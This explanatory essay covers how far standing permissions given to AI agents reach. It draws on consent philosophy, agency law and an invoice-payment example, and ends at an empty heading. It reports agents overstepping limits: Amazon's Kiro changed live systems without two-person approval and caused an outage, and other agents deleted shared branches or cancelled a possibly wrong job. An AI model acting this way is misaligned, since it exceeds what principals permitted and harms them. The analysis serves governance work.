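# Standing permissions for AI agents: how far they reach and when a change is material

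## What is a standing permission, and why is its reach disputed?

A standing permission is a permission that someone gives once to cover an open-ended series of later actions, so the holder need not ask each time. For example, a direct debit lets an electricity company collect each month's bill, whatever the amount. A spare key lets a neighbour in to feed the cat. People increasingly give standing permissions to AI agents, software that acts for a person or organisation (the principal) by sending messages, changing files or spending money. A permission's scope is the set of actions it covers. Principals rarely spell out the scope, and most disputes about it concern actions that nobody had in mind when the principal gave the permission.

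### What an agent is

*Trustworthy agents in practice*, a policy paper from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, defines an agent as an AI model that directs its own processes and use of tools when carrying out a task. Unlike a chatbot that answers a question and stops, an agent plans, acts, observes the result and adjusts, repeating these steps until it has finished or needs a person. In Anthropic's example, an agent processes photographed receipts from a business trip, reading the vendor and amount from each one and filing the expense in the company's system. If the system flags a hotel bill for exceeding the nightly cap, the agent may pause to ask whether it should fetch the expense policy before trying again.

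By itself, a language model only produces text. To act, it writes a tool call, a short structured request that names a tool and its inputs, such as a payment function with an account number and a sum. Other software, which engineers call the harness, runs the request and returns the result to the model as more text. *Engineering and Governing the Agent Harness* (Liu, 2026), a United Nations University report, defines the harness as the runtime infrastructure that mediates between a model's output and its external actions. The harness also supplies the model's instructions, keeps its memory and checks whether a tool call may go ahead.

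What an agent does depends heavily on this layer. Liu cites a demonstration in which an iterative loop around GPT-3.5, now a very old model, raised its accuracy on a set of coding tasks from 48.1% to 95.1%. *Are You Still the Agent I Authorized?* (Zhang and Zhang, 2026) treats the user as authorising the model plus its harness, because a new tool or an altered memory can change the agent's actions even if the model stays the same.

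Permissions also take effect in the harness. In Anthropic's apps, a user can set each kind of action to "always allow", "needs approval" or "block". For example, a user might let the agent read a calendar at any time but require approval for invitations. "Needs approval" gives per-action approval, where a person answers yes or no to one specific action just before the agent takes it. "Always allow" stores an allow rule, which lets every matching action run without a new approval. A principal can also give a standing permission in plain words, which the model then has to interpret.

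What the harness allows can differ from what the principal has permitted. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) analyses 695 documented incidents, including one from 2025 in which Amazon's Kiro agent was assigned to fix a bug. Because it ran with an engineer's high-level permissions, the agent changed live systems without the usual approval from two people, and a cloud service in mainland China went down for about thirteen hours. Nobody had told the agent it could do this, but its access made it possible.

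### Why people stop approving each action

Approving each action separately is probably the safe choice for a handful of actions, but agents ask for approval very often. Anthropic's engineering post *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users of Claude Code, the company's programming agent, approve 93% of the permission prompts they see, and uses the term approval fatigue for the way people stop paying close attention to what they approve. Anthropic's later *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) puts the figure at 97%.

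A high approval rate proves little on its own, because most commands that a coding agent proposes are harmless and should be approved. Better evidence comes from an experiment that Anthropic commissioned with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through each session, the text of one prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, and only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. Testers refused about 17% of the time early in a session and about 5% of the time after 50 or more prompts. They worked in a practice environment with nothing of their own at stake, which may have made them less careful, and Anthropic published the result in support of an automatic check that replaces the prompts. The setting is harder to blame for the decline during a session, because it was equally artificial throughout.

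Practitioners report something similar in themselves. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115 more, of whom 107 answered the questions about permissions. Of those 107, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% said they skim them, 20.6% said they approve by default, and 33.6% said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee complained that "every 10 seconds I have to click something", which defeated the point of using an agent to go faster.

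So people grant broader permissions. Anthropic found that by June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users of Claude Code had written at least one allow rule for shell commands, the typed instructions that control a computer directly. Many of these rules are very broad. A rule that lets the agent run any Python program, for example, lets it do nearly anything the user's own account can do. Anthropic found that 43% had rules of this sort, and another 5% allowed every shell command.

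OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's published rules for how its models should behave, makes a similar argument. Confirming every step is often impractical, and frequent trivial confirmations could train the user to say yes to everything. It therefore has the user and agent agree on a scope beforehand. In its example, a user asks for a business trip to London, and the agent proposes flights on given dates, a hotel near Canary Wharf, a total budget of $4,000, and making all bookings within 24 hours. The user approves once and the agent makes the bookings.

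People seem to pay more attention when they approve a whole piece of work than when they approve its steps. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans the agent presents before starting, compared with 3% of individual requests. But a long run of approvals is poor evidence that the principal wants a standing permission. Salerno and colleagues warn that repeated approval may reflect fatigue or delivery pressure. Of their respondents, 22.4% refuse blanket permission and prefer a prompt each time.

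### Every action differs from the last one

A principal who gives a standing permission cannot approve each later action individually, because those actions have not happened yet. She approves a type of action, and actions of that type differ from one another in countless ways. The philosopher Neil Manson illustrates the difficulty with everyday cases. *The Scope of Consent* (Manson, 2018) uses one of them to separate types of act from particular acts. In that case, a man borrows a camera with its owner's consent while wearing a tie with eagles on it. If the tie had shown beagles, he would have performed a different particular act, but nobody would think that the consent depended on the tie. In another case, a patient lets a clinician take blood, and the syringe turns out to come from Scotland. The patient knew nothing about the syringe and could not have intended that detail, but her permission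 still stands.

A permission can cover an action even if the principal doesn't know every feature of it, since otherwise it would cover no actions. But it doesn't cover every action. Someone who asks a shopkeeper for five red apples leaves open which red apples she gets, but she hasn't asked for green ones or for four. Manson calls this "open-but-bounded".

The bounds of a permission are hard to find. Manson imagines one person asking another for a kiss and hearing an eager yes. That yes plainly covers a kiss there and then. But the asker might first leave the room and return after a forty-minute bike ride, a week's holiday or twenty years. At some point the old yes no longer covers a kiss, and any exact cutoff would be arbitrary.

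An action can fall within a permission even if it differs from what the principal expected in a way that would have made her refuse. *The Scope of Consent* gives the example of a woman who consents to casual sex with a man who, unknown to her, takes it for the start of a relationship and pesters her for weeks. She would have refused had she known, but her consent was real and covered the act. Conversely, a patient with a phobia of Scottish things can make the syringe's origin matter to the scope of her consent simply by saying so. Rival accounts of scope, based on intention, communication or evidence, disagree about, among other things, whether the restriction would count if she only thought it.

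Agents face the same difficulty in more ordinary tasks. In an incident from Anthropic's internal log, a user asked an agent to "clean up old branches" (parallel lines of work in a software project). The agent listed the branches on the shared server and issued a command to delete those that matched a pattern, but the user may have meant only the copies on their own machine. Another user said "cancel my job", and the agent picked the job on the computing cluster with the closest name, which could have belonged to a colleague.

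Anthropic uses a second model to automatically review actions before they run. In most of the misses the company examined, this model correctly identified the danger but wrongly accepted something the user had said earlier as consent to the action. For example, "Clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) does not mention force-pushing, which overwrites shared history. At least for current models, judging danger seems easier than judging whether the user has consented.

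### "Pay our routine supplier invoices"

Suppose the office manager of a small firm gives an agent access to the invoice mailbox and the firm's bank account, and tells it to "pay our routine supplier invoices", which are typically about $400 each. For some weeks the agent pays them as they arrive. The payments differ in date, invoice number and exact amount, and nobody minds. Then one of the following happens.

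| Variation | What happens | What stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| Larger amount | A long-standing supplier bills $4,000 | Payee, bank account |
| New supplier | A company that has never billed the firm before sends an invoice for $400 | Amount |
| Changed bank details | The usual supplier's invoice shows a new account number | Amount, name of payee |
| Payment in advance | The usual supplier wants its $400 before it delivers | Amount, payee, bank account |
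| Lost discount | The agent pays each invoice on arrival, and the firm loses the 2% that the supplier takes off for a single monthly payment | Each payment, taken singly |
| New model | The agent's provider replaces the model behind it overnight | Every payment |
| A year's delay | The agent stands idle for a year and then pays an invoice under the old instruction | The wording of the instruction |

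Each of these is a variation, meaning any way a later action differs from what the principal had in mind. It helps to ask separately whether the action differed, whether its risks or side effects differed, and whether the agent or its circumstances differed.

The larger amount and the new supplier are differences in the action, and anyone comparing the payment with last month's would see them. Changed bank details are a small difference in the action, only a few digits, but they are a common sign of invoice fraud and make the firm much more likely to lose the money. If the firm pays in advance, it bears the risk that the goods never arrive. The lost discount is a side effect, a change the agent causes that was not part of the task, and it can't be seen in any single payment.

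A new model leaves the payments unchanged but changes what reads the invoices and judges which of them are "routine". Zhang and Zhang distinguish changes in the authorised agent from changes in its context, and point out that a change in context alone can matter: a coding agent that moves from editing files to publishing them has more consequential effects, although none of its components has changed. A year's delay is also a change in context, because in that time the firm may have changed its suppliers, its budget or its office manager. *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (Jenkins, Kitkowska and colleagues, 2026), a report on a workshop of thirty experts, identifies a need for research on how oversight duties should change when an agent is updated or connected to new tools.

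Keeping the questions separate is useful in practice. If the firm's payment tool caps each payment at $500 and pays only suppliers on a list, it blocks the $4,000 invoice and the one from the stranger, and allows the other five.

A material change is one that the old permission does not cover, so the agent needs new permission. Some changes deserve review without being material. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) similarly distinguishes changes that call for re-evaluation from the narrower class in which re-evaluation alters the agent's authority. On that approach, the same change may be material for one permission and immaterial for another. The office manager might run the new model on twenty old invoices, find that it handles them as the old one did, and leave the permission as it was. But if the manager had granted the permission on condition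 that a particular company's model did the work, switching to another company's model would end the permission, however well the test went.

People who agree on all of this still disagree about the invoices. *Delegation Rights* (2026) holds that authorisation should be specific to a task, so that permission for one workflow does not become a general licence to act inside an account, and that irreversible financial transfers should need additional confirmation. Because bank transfers are often hard to reverse, a strict reading would require the office manager to confirm even the ordinary $400 payment, which would leave nothing of the standing permission. *Toward a Science of Intent* (2026) starts from the opposite view, that institutions already delegate by approving rules instead of individual actions. Under its approach, the agent acts within the agreed limits, asks at the boundary, and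 escalates or abstains outside it, with a higher bar for more severe actions. The ordinary invoice then goes through, and the disagreement is about where the boundary lies for the other seven.

OpenAI's rules forbid an agent to leave the agreed scope, even when doing so seems to be in the user's best interest. Every scope must also have a time limit, after which the agent stops until the user confirms a new scope. An agent returning to the office manager's instruction after a year would therefore have to ask before paying anything.

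## What fixes the reach of a permission: intention, communication or evidence?

When the office manager tells an agent to pay the firm's routine supplier invoices, what she has in mind, what the agent takes her to mean and what the evidence supports are usually the same. When they differ, philosophers who write about consent disagree about which one determines what she has permitted. Their examples are mostly about borrowed property, medical treatment and sex, but the same question applies to the invoices.

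Tom Dougherty's book *The Scope of Consent* (2021) separates the question of what consent is from the question of which actions it permits. In *Review of Tom Dougherty, The Scope of Consent*, Elise Woodard illustrates the difference with the example of letting a friend stay in her summer home. The first question is whether she had to tell the friend or whether deciding privately was enough. The second is whether the friend may bring a partner or a dog. Dougherty compares three accounts that each answer both questions.

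### Three accounts of scope

On the intention account, which Dougherty calls the mental account, consent is a state of mind. A permission covers an action if and only if the giver intends to release the other person from the duty not to do it. The main argument appeals to autonomy. Rights over our homes, bodies and money let us decide what happens to them, and we have most control if our decision takes effect without being communicated. The legal philosopher Heidi Hurd holds a view of this kind in *The Moral Magic of Consent* (1996) and borrows its details from criminal law. Roughly, the person consenting must intend whatever the other person would have to know to be guilty of the offence. Alexander, Hurd and Westen defend the view against Dougherty in *Consent Does Not Require Communication*. They accept that a promise must be communicated, but hold that consent can change what others may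 do before anyone hears of it.

Dougherty objects that intentions often rest on mistakes. In Woodard's version of the case, a host says "Please, bring your dog!" to a guest she believes owns a golden retriever, but the guest owns a Labrador. The host intended to permit a golden retriever, so on a strict reading of the rule the guest may not bring the Labrador, although the invitation plainly covers it. Dougherty thinks it would cover the Labrador even if the host had privately meant to keep Labradors out, because the public meaning of her words outweighs her private intention. Danielle Bromwich, reviewing *The Scope of Consent* in *The Philosophical Review*, describes an owner who offers to lend a car only because she believes it won't start, so she says yes without intending anyone to drive it.

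As Woodard points out, a defender of the intention account can reply that there was no consent in such cases, and the guest or borrower is merely blameless for relying on apparent consent. Examples alone can't refute this reply, because a reader may not be able to tell whether the person had permission or made an excusable mistake.

On the communication account, the giver consents only if the receiver correctly interprets her as giving permission, and the permission covers only the actions he correctly takes her to permit. The argument for this account is that consent is supposed to give us control over how others treat us, and we don't control someone who isn't acting on our permission. Dougherty's counterexample is a note telling a friend that he may borrow the car. The account implies that the friend has no permission until he reads the note, which Dougherty finds counterintuitive.

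Bromwich thinks this may be the right result. If the note falls behind a shelf and the friend takes the car anyway, he can't justify himself by pointing to a note he never saw. But the communication account also requires the giver to have intended the action, so even if it is right about the unread note, the Labrador case remains a problem for it.

Dougherty's own proposal is the evidential account. Consent, on this view, is behaviour that deliberately expresses the giver's will about what the receiver does, either by giving permission or by making a request. The Due Diligence Principle then determines the scope. Jonathan Ichikawa (2022), in *Abstract Methods, Duties of Care, and the Scope of Consent*, sets out its full wording, which comes to this: at a given time, the consent that X gives to Y covers an action if and only if

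1. X has given consent and has not revoked it;
2. the available reliable evidence is good enough to support the reading that X means the consent to apply to Y's doing this; and
3. the enhanced reliable evidence is good enough to support the same reading.

Evidence is reliable if both parties must reasonably accept that it bears on how to interpret the consent. It can include conventions, the conversation and what the receiver of consent knows about the giver, and no source automatically overrides the others. Enhanced evidence is what the receiver would have after making the inquiries he has a duty to make. How much evidence is enough depends on the stakes, including the consequences of a misunderstanding. Woodard counts evidence as "available" if it is within the receiver's reach, even if he hasn't noticed it, whereas Ichikawa counts only evidence he already has. An unread message in a mailbox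 the agent can access would therefore be available evidence only on Woodard's reading.

The argument for the evidential account is that consent matters because the receiver can appeal to it to justify his conduct to the giver. Neither a private thought nor an interpretation that only the receiver finds natural can provide that justification. Intentions still matter on this account, because the evidence is evidence of what the giver intended.

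The Due Diligence Principle is appealing in medicine, but it also has an odd result. If a patient agrees to a biopsy in faltering English, the doctor should make sure that she has understood. Most people would say that the doctor doesn't yet know whether she consented, but Ichikawa argues that, under the principle, the doctor should conclude that she hasn't. If the doctor then learns more about how she speaks and which medical terms she knows, the evidence may become good enough to bring the biopsy within her consent, although she has done nothing in the meantime.

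Ichikawa makes the same point with an example in which a neighbour asks to have friends over in the owner's back yard. The owner nods and says yes, but a passing train drowns out the words. The natural description is that the neighbour probably has permission and ought to check, but the principle implies that he lacks permission.

### Which descriptions of an act matter

Manson approaches scope by asking which facts about an act the giver of a permission needs to have had in mind. To explain why the patient's permission extends to the Scottish syringe, Manson's *The Scope of Consent* adapts an idea of Hurd's about mens rea, the "guilty mind" that criminal law requires for many offences. It makes sense to ask whether someone had a guilty mind about piercing another person's skin, but not about using an item made in Scotland, which no norm forbids.

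Consent works against the same background of norms, since it permits acts that would otherwise be wrong. The giver therefore needs to understand the act under the description that makes it wrong without her consent. For the syringe, that description is piercing her skin to take blood. For the borrowed camera, it is using her property, so the pattern on the borrower's tie is irrelevant. A permission then covers the otherwise forbidden acts that the giver intends to permit and has the power to permit, by the people she has in mind. If one joint owner lets a friend use something that the other owner has already sold, she permits nothing, however clear her words, because she no longer has the power to permit its use.

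This filter can't explain why an eager yes wouldn't cover a kiss twenty years later, since that kiss falls under the same forbidden description as a kiss on the spot. Manson explains this limit by how people communicate. A shopkeeper who hears "five red apples" doesn't ask whether the customer wants pictures of apples, or wants the apples on her deathbed. Shopkeeper and customer both rely on shared background knowledge, and anyone who wants something unusual ought to mention it. We can be much less certain how much of this background an AI agent shares with the office manager than how much two people in a shop share.

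The duty to mention unusual wishes is also relevant to restrictions that the giver keeps to herself. If the patient with the phobia says that she won't have a Scottish syringe, a clinician who doesn't know where the syringe was made must find out before using it. If she could easily have said so but stayed silent, a clinician who uses a Scottish syringe wrongs her on the intention account, though perhaps blamelessly. Those who think that consent requires a public act hold that the clinician does not wrong her at all. Manson compares her silence to a promise to help clean a car, made with the silent reservation "only if there is a total eclipse today". Few would think the reservation releases the promisor, but Manson offers the analogy only as an illustration and leaves the question open.

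The same reasoning supports consent to things nobody has yet thought of. Biobanks store blood and tissue samples for research projects that may not exist when a donor gives the sample, and some people doubt that she can consent to unknown research. Manson thinks she clearly can, since consent in general is open but bounded. Hers is broad, but it does not let the biobank sell her data or pass it to the police or an insurer. (Research ethics adds a separate demand for informed consent, with its own rules about what researchers must disclose.)

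Descriptions also give the intention account a better answer to the dog case. Dougherty's *Deception and Consent* discusses Hurd's example of Alice, who sleeps with a man she takes to be Robert Redford. Alice consented if she intended to sleep with "that man", whoever he was, but not if she intended to sleep with the film star. Hurd thinks that most intentions are of the second kind and hold only under a description. So the host could have intended to admit "my guest's dog", in which case the breed would not matter. But she may have had "my guest's dog" and "the golden retriever" in mind at once, and the intention account needs a way to choose between them that doesn't just rely on our sense of which answer is right.

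### Would she have refused had she known?

A simpler test is whether the giver would have refused had she known the facts. Dougherty once defended a version of it in *Sex, Lies, and Consent* (2013), arguing that anyone who deceives another person into sex by concealing a "deal breaker" lacks valid consent, even if the lie concerns only a job or an attitude to pets. A deal breaker is a feature that makes someone unwilling, all things considered, to go ahead. On this view, each person decides which features count, since ranking them for everyone would be moralising about other people's reasons.

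Dougherty's argument rests on the claim that we waive exactly those rights that we intend to waive. Intentions leave much open, as when a customer lets a hairdresser make any of countless snips. They also have unstated limits, so someone who agrees to a friend bringing her dog has not agreed to a rabid dog, even if rabies never crossed his mind. Dougherty concludes that a permission covers an event only if the giver would still be happy to go along with it knowing all its features.

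In the paper's main non-sexual example, Aisha wants to bring her dog into a flat whose owner loathes Chihuahuas. She tells him it is a Great Dane, and he hands over the key. When he comes home to a Chihuahua, she can hardly argue that he agreed to let her dog in. In a harder case, a woman lets a friend store antique skis in her basement. Neither knows that the skis once belonged to Stalin, and she would have refused had she known. Dougherty accepts that she did not validly consent. He says we are reluctant to criticise the friend because his innocent ignorance excuses him.

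Manson's reply, *How not to think about the ethics of deceiving into sex* (2017), uses a case much like that of the woman whose casual partner pestered her. In Manson's case, a woman has a casual night with a man and later decides that she wants to marry him. She would have refused that night had she known, because she has always wanted a long courtship with the person she marries. Her consent was still valid. The test would count it as invalid because of what she learned only later, so it would turn many ordinary regrets into wrongs. The test also gives the wrong result for the office manager's lost discount. She would have told the agent to wait for the monthly bill had she known about the 2%, but it doesn't follow that each payment was unauthorised.

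Manson also points out that deal breakers vary in strength. Suppose a man dyes his hair to hide his age from a woman who generally avoids older men. She might well have slept with him anyway, so his age is only a weak deal breaker. If a man lies about his faith to a devout woman who would rather die than sleep with someone outside her religion, the deal breaker is much stronger. On the theory that Manson defends against Dougherty, only a strong deal breaker makes consent involuntary enough to be invalid. Manson doesn't say how strong it must be, and notes that theories of coercion have the same difficulty.

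Permitting a particular person also differs from permitting a kind of person. If a woman puts out winter clothes with a sign saying they are free for the homeless, anyone who takes them without being homeless wrongs her. If she instead leaves a parcel for Bob, wrongly believing that he is homeless, Bob may take it, because she gave it to him in particular. Her belief was her reason for giving permission, not a limit on it. One can tell the cases apart by asking whether anyone else of the same kind would also have been allowed to act. This seems right for Bob, who did nothing to cause the mistake, but it is less convincing for Aisha, who lied to get the key.

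Tilton and Jenkins Ichikawa (2021), in *Not What I Agreed To*, offer another way to separate serious deceptions from minor ones. They argue that the victim's consent is valid but may not cover what happened, and that the conventional meaning of the agreement helps determine whether it does. They use this to distinguish secretly removing a condom from telling a white lie.

The test fails in the other direction as well. Dougherty's book describes a car owner who is happy for others to use the car but has never said so. A stranger who breaks in and drives off doesn't have consent, despite the owner's willingness. What someone would have said is still useful as evidence. Aisha knew that the owner in her case would refuse a Chihuahua, so on the evidential account his permission didn't cover hers. Dougherty's book abandons the deal-breaker view and relies on evidence about the giver's will instead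 of her private objections.

### Can the evidential account guide anyone?

Woodard's main practical complaint is that the account is too demanding for the receiver to apply and gives him too little guidance. The receiver has to know which evidence the giver must reasonably accept, how burdensome inquiry would be, and how bad a mistake would be, and then weigh all this against convention and personal history. Philosophers' examples stipulate most of these facts, but people in real disputes disagree about them. Bromwich adds that the principle gives no answer where people's intuitions about reasonableness conflict, and Dougherty concedes that the account depends heavily on the notion of reasonable acceptance.

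Woodard also finds the account unstable. Dougherty holds that nobody can consent by accident, yet allows consent to cover actions that the person giving it never meant to permit. Woodard asks why control should matter for whether someone consents but not for what the consent covers. Dougherty has expressed some willingness to accept accidental consent, but resists it for sex.

The objection that the evidential account is too demanding for the receiver is the easier one to answer. The receiver can't read minds, so even on the intention account he needs much the same evidence before he can responsibly act. The evidential account requires no more investigation, but on that account the evidence also determines what the giver has permitted, not only what the receiver may reasonably believe.

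The complaint about guidance also has a partial answer, because the parties can settle beforehand what will count as evidence, for example by naming the person whose approval counts or the file that holds the correct bank details. Neither can reasonably reject that evidence later. This helps least in situations that nobody foresaw, where the account relies on a judgement of reasonableness, much as agency law relies on how a reasonable agent would read an instruction.

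Ichikawa objects that the doctor's research seems to create the patient's consent, and this objection calls for a change to the theory. Ichikawa would separate the duty to check from the question of whether there was consent. The neighbour who has friends over without checking treats the owner's rights recklessly but does not violate them, because the owner did say yes. Dougherty (2018) had already defended a separate duty of this kind in *Affirmative Consent and Due Diligence*, arguing that sexual partners must take adequate steps to find out whether the other is willing. The paper deliberately takes no side on whether consent is a state of mind or behaviour.

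On both versions, a person in doubt should check. They differ on whether a payment made without checking is unauthorised or merely careless. For AI agents, it seems preferable to treat checking as a duty separate from the reach of the permission. An agent that reads more of the manager's mail should become surer of what she has permitted, but it would be strange if its reading could enlarge the permission.

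### The changed bank details

Suppose the usual supplier's invoice arrives with a new bank account number, and the agent pays it without checking. The manager meant the agent to pay her supplier. If her intention fixes the reach of the permission, she permitted the payment if the supplier has changed banks, but not if a fraudster sent the invoice. The agent may see the same invoice in both cases, so her intention can be used to judge the payment afterwards, but the agent can't use it to decide whether to pay.

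The communication account gives the same answer if the agent understood the manager correctly. But suppose she meant only the bank details on file, and the agent took "routine" to include anything in the supplier's name. The agent has then misread her, so the payment is outside the permission even if the supplier really has moved.

On the evidential account, the payment is probably outside the permission in either case. Because fraud is a real possibility, the agent needs strong evidence that the manager would count this as paying her supplier, and one invoice is weak evidence. If the agent calls the supplier on the number already on file and confirms the change, the payment falls within the permission.

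The accounts differ more clearly when a message goes unread. Suppose the manager had restricted the agent to the details on file, then wrote to approve the new ones, and the agent pays using the new details before reading her message. On the intention account she had already permitted the payment, but on the communication account she had not. On the evidential account, the answer depends on whether "available" evidence includes mail that the agent could have read but didn't.

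### Can a software agent seek more evidence?

An agent is in some ways well placed to meet a duty of inquiry, because it can search years of correspondence and compare an invoice with every earlier one in seconds. The duty depends partly on how much effort inquiry takes, so an agent that can check records with almost no effort should probably check more than a busy clerk. Questions to the manager are more burdensome, because too many of them cause approval fatigue.

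The evidence also has to be reliable in Dougherty's sense. If the invoice comes with a note saying the manager has already approved the new details, she has no reason to accept a stranger's message as evidence of what she meant. The agent should give the note no weight and look for something she wrote herself.

Evidence of someone's wishes also can't replace a permission. *Consent Chain Degradation in Embodied Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a "consent inference problem" for robots that infer a user's goals and act without being asked. The Due Diligence Principle rules out treating such an inference as consent, because its first condition requires that the person has actually given consent. An agent may correctly predict that the manager would like the office repainted, but her instruction about invoices doesn't let it hire a painter.

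Judging when the evidence is good enough is harder. *Toward a Science of Intent* puts Dougherty's idea that the standard rises with the stakes in numerical form. For each action *a*, the agent estimates the probability that it meets four conditions, concerning the meaning of the request, the supporting evidence, the procedure and the institution's rules. The agent goes ahead only if this estimate reaches a threshold α(R(a)), where R(a) measures the severity of the action and α never falls as severity rises. This works only if the estimate is accurate, and most of the misses Anthropic examined in its reviewing model were misjudgements of consent.

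It is unclear whether software can owe anyone a duty. Dougherty's argument is about one person justifying himself to another, and a program may be unable to do that in the relevant sense. But the firm that deploys the agent can owe the duty and have the agent gather the evidence, provided that the agent records what it found and why it went ahead. Salerno and colleagues found that practitioners care whether they can work out afterwards what an agent did, and recommend that permission systems separate what an agent may do from what the user asked for. The evidential account supports this separation, because an allow rule for the payment tool is only weak evidence that the manager meant to permit any particular payment.

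## How does the law of agency decide whether an act was authorised?

Owners have long had other people run their mines, sell their goods and sign their papers, so judges had to decide what a general permission covers well before software agents existed. American judges often start from the Restatement (Third) of Agency, a systematic statement of the case law. The Restatement isn't legislation, because its publisher, the American Law Institute, is a private body of judges, lawyers and academics.

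### What the agent could reasonably believe

The basic rule, in section 2.01 of the American Law Institute's *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts* (2006), is that an agent has actual authority if, when acting, the agent reasonably believes that the principal wishes the act, and that belief fits what the principal has conveyed by words or conduct. A principal's unexpressed wish therefore confers no authority, and neither does an agent's sincere but unreasonable belief. Among philosophers' accounts of consent, the evidential account comes closest to this rule.

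Open Casebook's *Agency* (2025), a free teaching text, explains section 2.02 with examples. Express authority covers what the principal directly told the agent to do. Implied authority covers acts "necessary or incidental" to achieving the principal's objectives. A driver told to take a package across the country may buy petrol on the principal's behalf without being told to, but may not sell the principal's house, because no reasonable person would think that delivering a package involves selling it.

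In a harder example, Paul hires Adam to buy some first-edition gaming books. Adam may sign a purchase contract, since that is how people buy such things. But suppose the seller is Paul's enemy from junior high school and has added a clause sending any claim over the bullying Paul suffered there to private arbitration. Signing would give up Paul's right to a trial over something unrelated to the books, so Adam lacks authority to sign. The casebook adds a real case, *Yazedjian v. ARC Santa Catalina* (2018), in which a tax and estate-planning lawyer signed an arbitration agreement that came with a client's hospital admission form. The court held that the lawyer had no authority to sign it.

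The office manager's agent could easily meet the same problem if a supplier moved its billing to an online portal and asked customers to accept new terms before downloading an invoice. Creating a login is incidental to paying the invoice, but accepting a clause that gives up the firm's right to sue over faulty goods is not, even if both take one click on the same page.

If an agent knows what the principal means by a word, that meaning governs, however unusual it is. So if the manager uses "routine" only for suppliers on her own list, and the agent knows this, a $400 invoice from a supplier not on the list falls outside the agent's authority. Otherwise, the instruction means what a reasonable person in the agent's position would take it to mean in context. That context includes the circumstances the agent has notice of and the agent's duty to act loyally for the principal's benefit.

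That duty is relevant to the lost discount. The words "pay our routine supplier invoices" permit payment on arrival. But once an agent has seen that a supplier gives a 2% discount for a single monthly payment, it can hardly still believe that the manager wants to pay early and lose the money. Payments it made before then remain authorised. It is less clear what software "has notice" of if it can search ten years of the firm's email but has opened only this morning's.

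### Reading an old instruction today

Deborah DeMott, who was the Restatement's principal drafter, explains in *Defining agency and its scope* (2015) that an agent must interpret instructions as the principal would wish at the time the agent decides how to act. The principal stays in control throughout and can add instructions at any point. DeMott therefore describes an agent as an extension of the principal, whereas a trustee may be a substitute who decides what is best for someone else. An agent who thinks the firm should pay down its overdraft before paying its suppliers can tell the manager so, but can't act on that opinion.

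Because the principal's present wishes count, the scope of a standing permission can change without anyone rewording it. If the manager has approved three invoices from a new supplier, a clerk may reasonably start to treat that supplier as routine. The inference is weaker for a software agent if the manager approves nearly everything that appears on her screen.

DeMott also distinguishes the loose consent that gives an agent authority from the exact consent that excuses disloyalty. The principal gives the loose kind in advance, and the agent relies on it when dealing with other people. It can leave many outcomes open, and it can bind her to a deal she doesn't want by the time the agent makes it.

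The standard is much higher for disloyalty, such as taking a commission from one of the suppliers. Under section 8.06, the agent must act in good faith, deal fairly and disclose the material facts that would reasonably affect the principal's judgement, unless she already knows them or doesn't want to know them. Her consent must concern either a specific act or acts "of a specified type" that could reasonably be expected in the ordinary course of the relationship. DeMott compares this with consent to an intentional tort, such as a blow, which is effective only if the person is actually willing for it to happen.

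Under agency law, a standing permission can cover even conflicts of interest, provided the principal knows what kind of conflict she is accepting. With AI agents, the conflict may well come from the provider. If shops pay the maker of a shopping agent to favour their products, a general instruction to buy the groceries would not be enough to excuse that conflict.

### How authority ends

A principal can normally revoke an agent's authority by telling the agent, and the revocation takes effect when the agent has notice of it. Under section 3.09, authority can also end without being revoked, when circumstances arise from which the agent should reasonably conclude that the principal would no longer assent to the agent's acting on her behalf.

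Section 3.09 resembles the test that asks whether the giver would have refused had she known the facts, but it is much narrower. It applies only when circumstances change and the agent should have concluded from the change that the principal would no longer consent. Under this rule, discovering that Stalin once owned a pair of skis would not show that their owner's friend had lacked permission to store them all along.

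The section is about the agent's authority to act at all. If a supplier's bank details change, the manager still wants her suppliers paid, and whether a payment to the new account is authorised falls under section 2.02. But if the firm sells the division that the invoices belong to, and the news arrives in the mailbox that the agent reads, the agent should realise that the manager would no longer want it to pay that division's bills.

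It is harder to judge whether a permission still holds after a year without use. Section 3.09 sets no time limit, and if the firm has kept the same suppliers and the same manager, the delay alone may not suggest that she has changed her mind. OpenAI's requirement that every scope expire is cruder, but it sets a definite end, whereas the Restatement leaves the agent to judge.

A firm may still be bound by an agent's acts after it ends the agent's authority. An agent has apparent authority when a third party reasonably believes, because of something the principal said or did, that the agent may act for the principal. Under section 3.11, apparent authority lasts until that belief is no longer reasonable. A supplier that has dealt with the agent for months might hold the firm to an order placed the day after the manager withdrew permission, if nobody had told the supplier.

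### Powers that a general grant leaves out

A power of attorney authorises someone to act for another person in legal or financial matters, and courts have traditionally read such documents strictly. Justice Neil Gorsuch collects old examples in his concurring opinion in *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* (2026), in which the Supreme Court held that an emergency-powers statute did not let the President impose tariffs.

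In *Attwood v. Munnings* (1827), a document let an agent act "generally" for the principal and do whatever was advisable in his affairs. The court held that the agent was not authorised to accept certain debts on the principal's behalf, because the document did not expressly give him that power. In *Hawtayne v. Bourne* (1841), the court held that the manager of a mine had no authority to borrow money on the owner's credit, even in a sudden emergency, because borrowing was not part of the usual way of running a mine. The decision stops agents from claiming new powers in every crisis, though it seems harsh on a manager trying to keep a mine going.

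Gorsuch reasons that principals write broad grants because they can't foresee everything, and that strict reading protects them from agents tempted to exploit the breadth. He chose these cases to show that a disputed rule about presidential power has old roots, so they may not be a balanced sample of agency law. Section 2.02 of the Restatement relies on reasonable understanding instead of strict reading. The two approaches give the same result for Paul's bullying claims, but they might well give different results for the mine.

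Section 201 of the Uniform Power of Attorney Act of 2006, a model statute that many American states have adopted, lists powers that an agent has only if the document expressly grants them. They include making gifts, changing a beneficiary designation (who receives a life insurance payout, for example), creating or changing a trust, and delegating the agent's authority to someone else. Even a document that lets the agent do everything the principal could do does not grant these powers. On the Act's standard form, the principal initials each one separately to grant it.

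Most of these acts give away property or control, and the principal may not find out until it is too late to object. A firm could draw up a similar list for its software agent, covering acts such as changing the bank details on file, forgiving a debt or passing its access to another agent. The Restatement likewise allows an agent to appoint a subagent only with authority to do so. A list is more predictable than a judge's strict reading, but it covers only the dangers that somebody thought of.

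### The babysitter with the credit card

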